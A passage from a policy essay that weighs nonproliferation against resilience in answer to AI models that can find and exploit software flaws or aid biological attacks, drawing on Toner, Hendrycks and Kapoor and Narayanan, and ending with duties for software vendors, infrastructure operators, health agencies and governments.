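Some evidence suggests that haste caused the outages, but it is incomplete. Officials found no sign that the outages were connected. Microsoft partly blamed a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. The defect stayed hidden for months, so a few more days of testing might not have revealed it. Still, operators have good reason not to install every patch as fast as possible. In the software example, cutting the work from three months to one would add two months of slack, but a hospital that shuts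 down its own systems with a rushed patch causes some of the same harm as an attack.

Operators can save time with less risk by rushing only the patches for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and testing the others properly. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4 per cent. That count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and the approach will become less safe if cheap AI lets attackers exploit many more of the remaining flaws.

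### Nonproliferation or resilience

Some people think preparation will never be enough, and that governments must keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists altogether. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made this case with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). As Toner summarises it, their nonproliferation plan would track advanced chips, secure the weights of models that could do catastrophic harm, and build in safeguards against misuse. The plan is aimed at rogue actors, and *Superintelligence Strategy* covers competition between great powers separately.

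The argument for nonproliferation is that AI that is good at programming and science could make it much easier to disable infrastructure or create a new pathogen. Some people would try, society can't yet reliably stop them, and one success might kill thousands or even millions of people. Toner accepts all of this but rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore deny access indefinitely.

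Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, favour resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary government action. They judge how extraordinary a government measure is by how far it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who have not caused the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. The export order of June 2026 fits these criteria well. Commerce acted on a feared misuse, restricted Anthropic and its customers instead of any attacker, and issued the order by a letter that took effect immediately.

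They object to nonproliferation partly on practical grounds. Rivals can match the best models within months, so a government trying to stop the spread would have to restrict open weights, then hosted access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Each new technology with dangerous uses would bring demands for the same restrictions, and emergency powers would become permanent. The policy could also fail suddenly. If a cheaper way to train models made the controls useless, a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

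They also point out that defenders have coped with a similar change before. For years, free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes, have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Governments did not ban these tools, and defenders used them to make software safer.

The comparison with fuzzers is helpful but has limits. A fuzzer finds a crash and an expert has to do the rest, whereas K3.1 Pro can sometimes carry out an entire attack on a simulated network for $42. The companies that gained most from fuzzers had engineers to run them and fix the bugs they found. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies are poorly defended, and that the change will not be smooth unless somebody pays for it.

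Supporters of nonproliferation can also argue that some threats leave no adequate defence. Software makers can patch flaws, but nobody can immunise people in advance against a pathogen that has never existed. Even a quickly designed vaccine would reach most people after the first wave of deaths. If the slack is minus two years, they would say, telling people to prepare cannot replace keeping the capability out of the wrong hands during those two years.

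Kapoor and Narayanan's best answer is that a biological attack requires many steps after the AI gives advice. Governments can control dangerous materials, screen DNA orders and pay trusted experts to look for gaps, and these measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Screening only works if it covers nearly every supplier, and three years is a long time to go without it if a single failure could kill millions.

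The same case is also a problem for nonproliferation. If Toner is right about falling costs, controls on chips and weights can only delay the spread of a capability, and someone still has to build defences while the controls work.

Delaying a capability's spread can be combined with preparing for it, and advocates of the two approaches disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner supports keeping frontier capabilities private for months or years before open release. She finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. The two sides still disagree about how long a restriction should last and how much power a government may take to enforce it.

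Delaying attackers by a month adds as much slack as finishing defences a month sooner. But a restriction that also denies defenders the model can delay them more than it delays attackers, as the June order may have done. For software, this favours short restrictions that exempt defenders, along with much more money for repairs. The case for a longer restriction is strongest where defence takes years and one failure would be catastrophic, provided the restriction covers only the dangerous biological capability and work on the safeguard has already begun. Toner admits that if AI advances fast enough, even combining these measures may not prevent disaster.

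### Who has to act

Software vendors have the most important job, because usually only they can repair their products. They need enough staff to handle many more vulnerability reports, and they should run the best models they can get on their own code before attackers do. When an AI developer announces a new hacking capability, vendors should assume that an open-weight equivalent is four to seven months away and plan to finish their repairs before then.

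Power companies, banks and hospitals can't write most of these patches, but they decide when to install them. They need an accurate list of the software they run, a way to test updates on a few machines first, and backups that an intruder can't reach from the main network. A hospital with two technicians will need help from its suppliers or the government to do this.

Health agencies have to act on forecasts because their defences take the longest to build. They can stockpile protective equipment fairly quickly, but vaccine platforms, disease monitoring and the screening of DNA orders need laws or budgets that last for years. A ministry that waits for proof that a model has helped someone make a pathogen will start too late.

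Governments have to pay for defences that no company has reason to fund. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have neglected these defences because they require legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while an order to an AI company needs only a signature. Governments can also tell defenders about new capabilities sooner. Government testers see closed models months before equivalent open models appear, so a public summary on the day a closed model is released would give most defenders more time to prepare than a thorough report on an open model that attackers already have.
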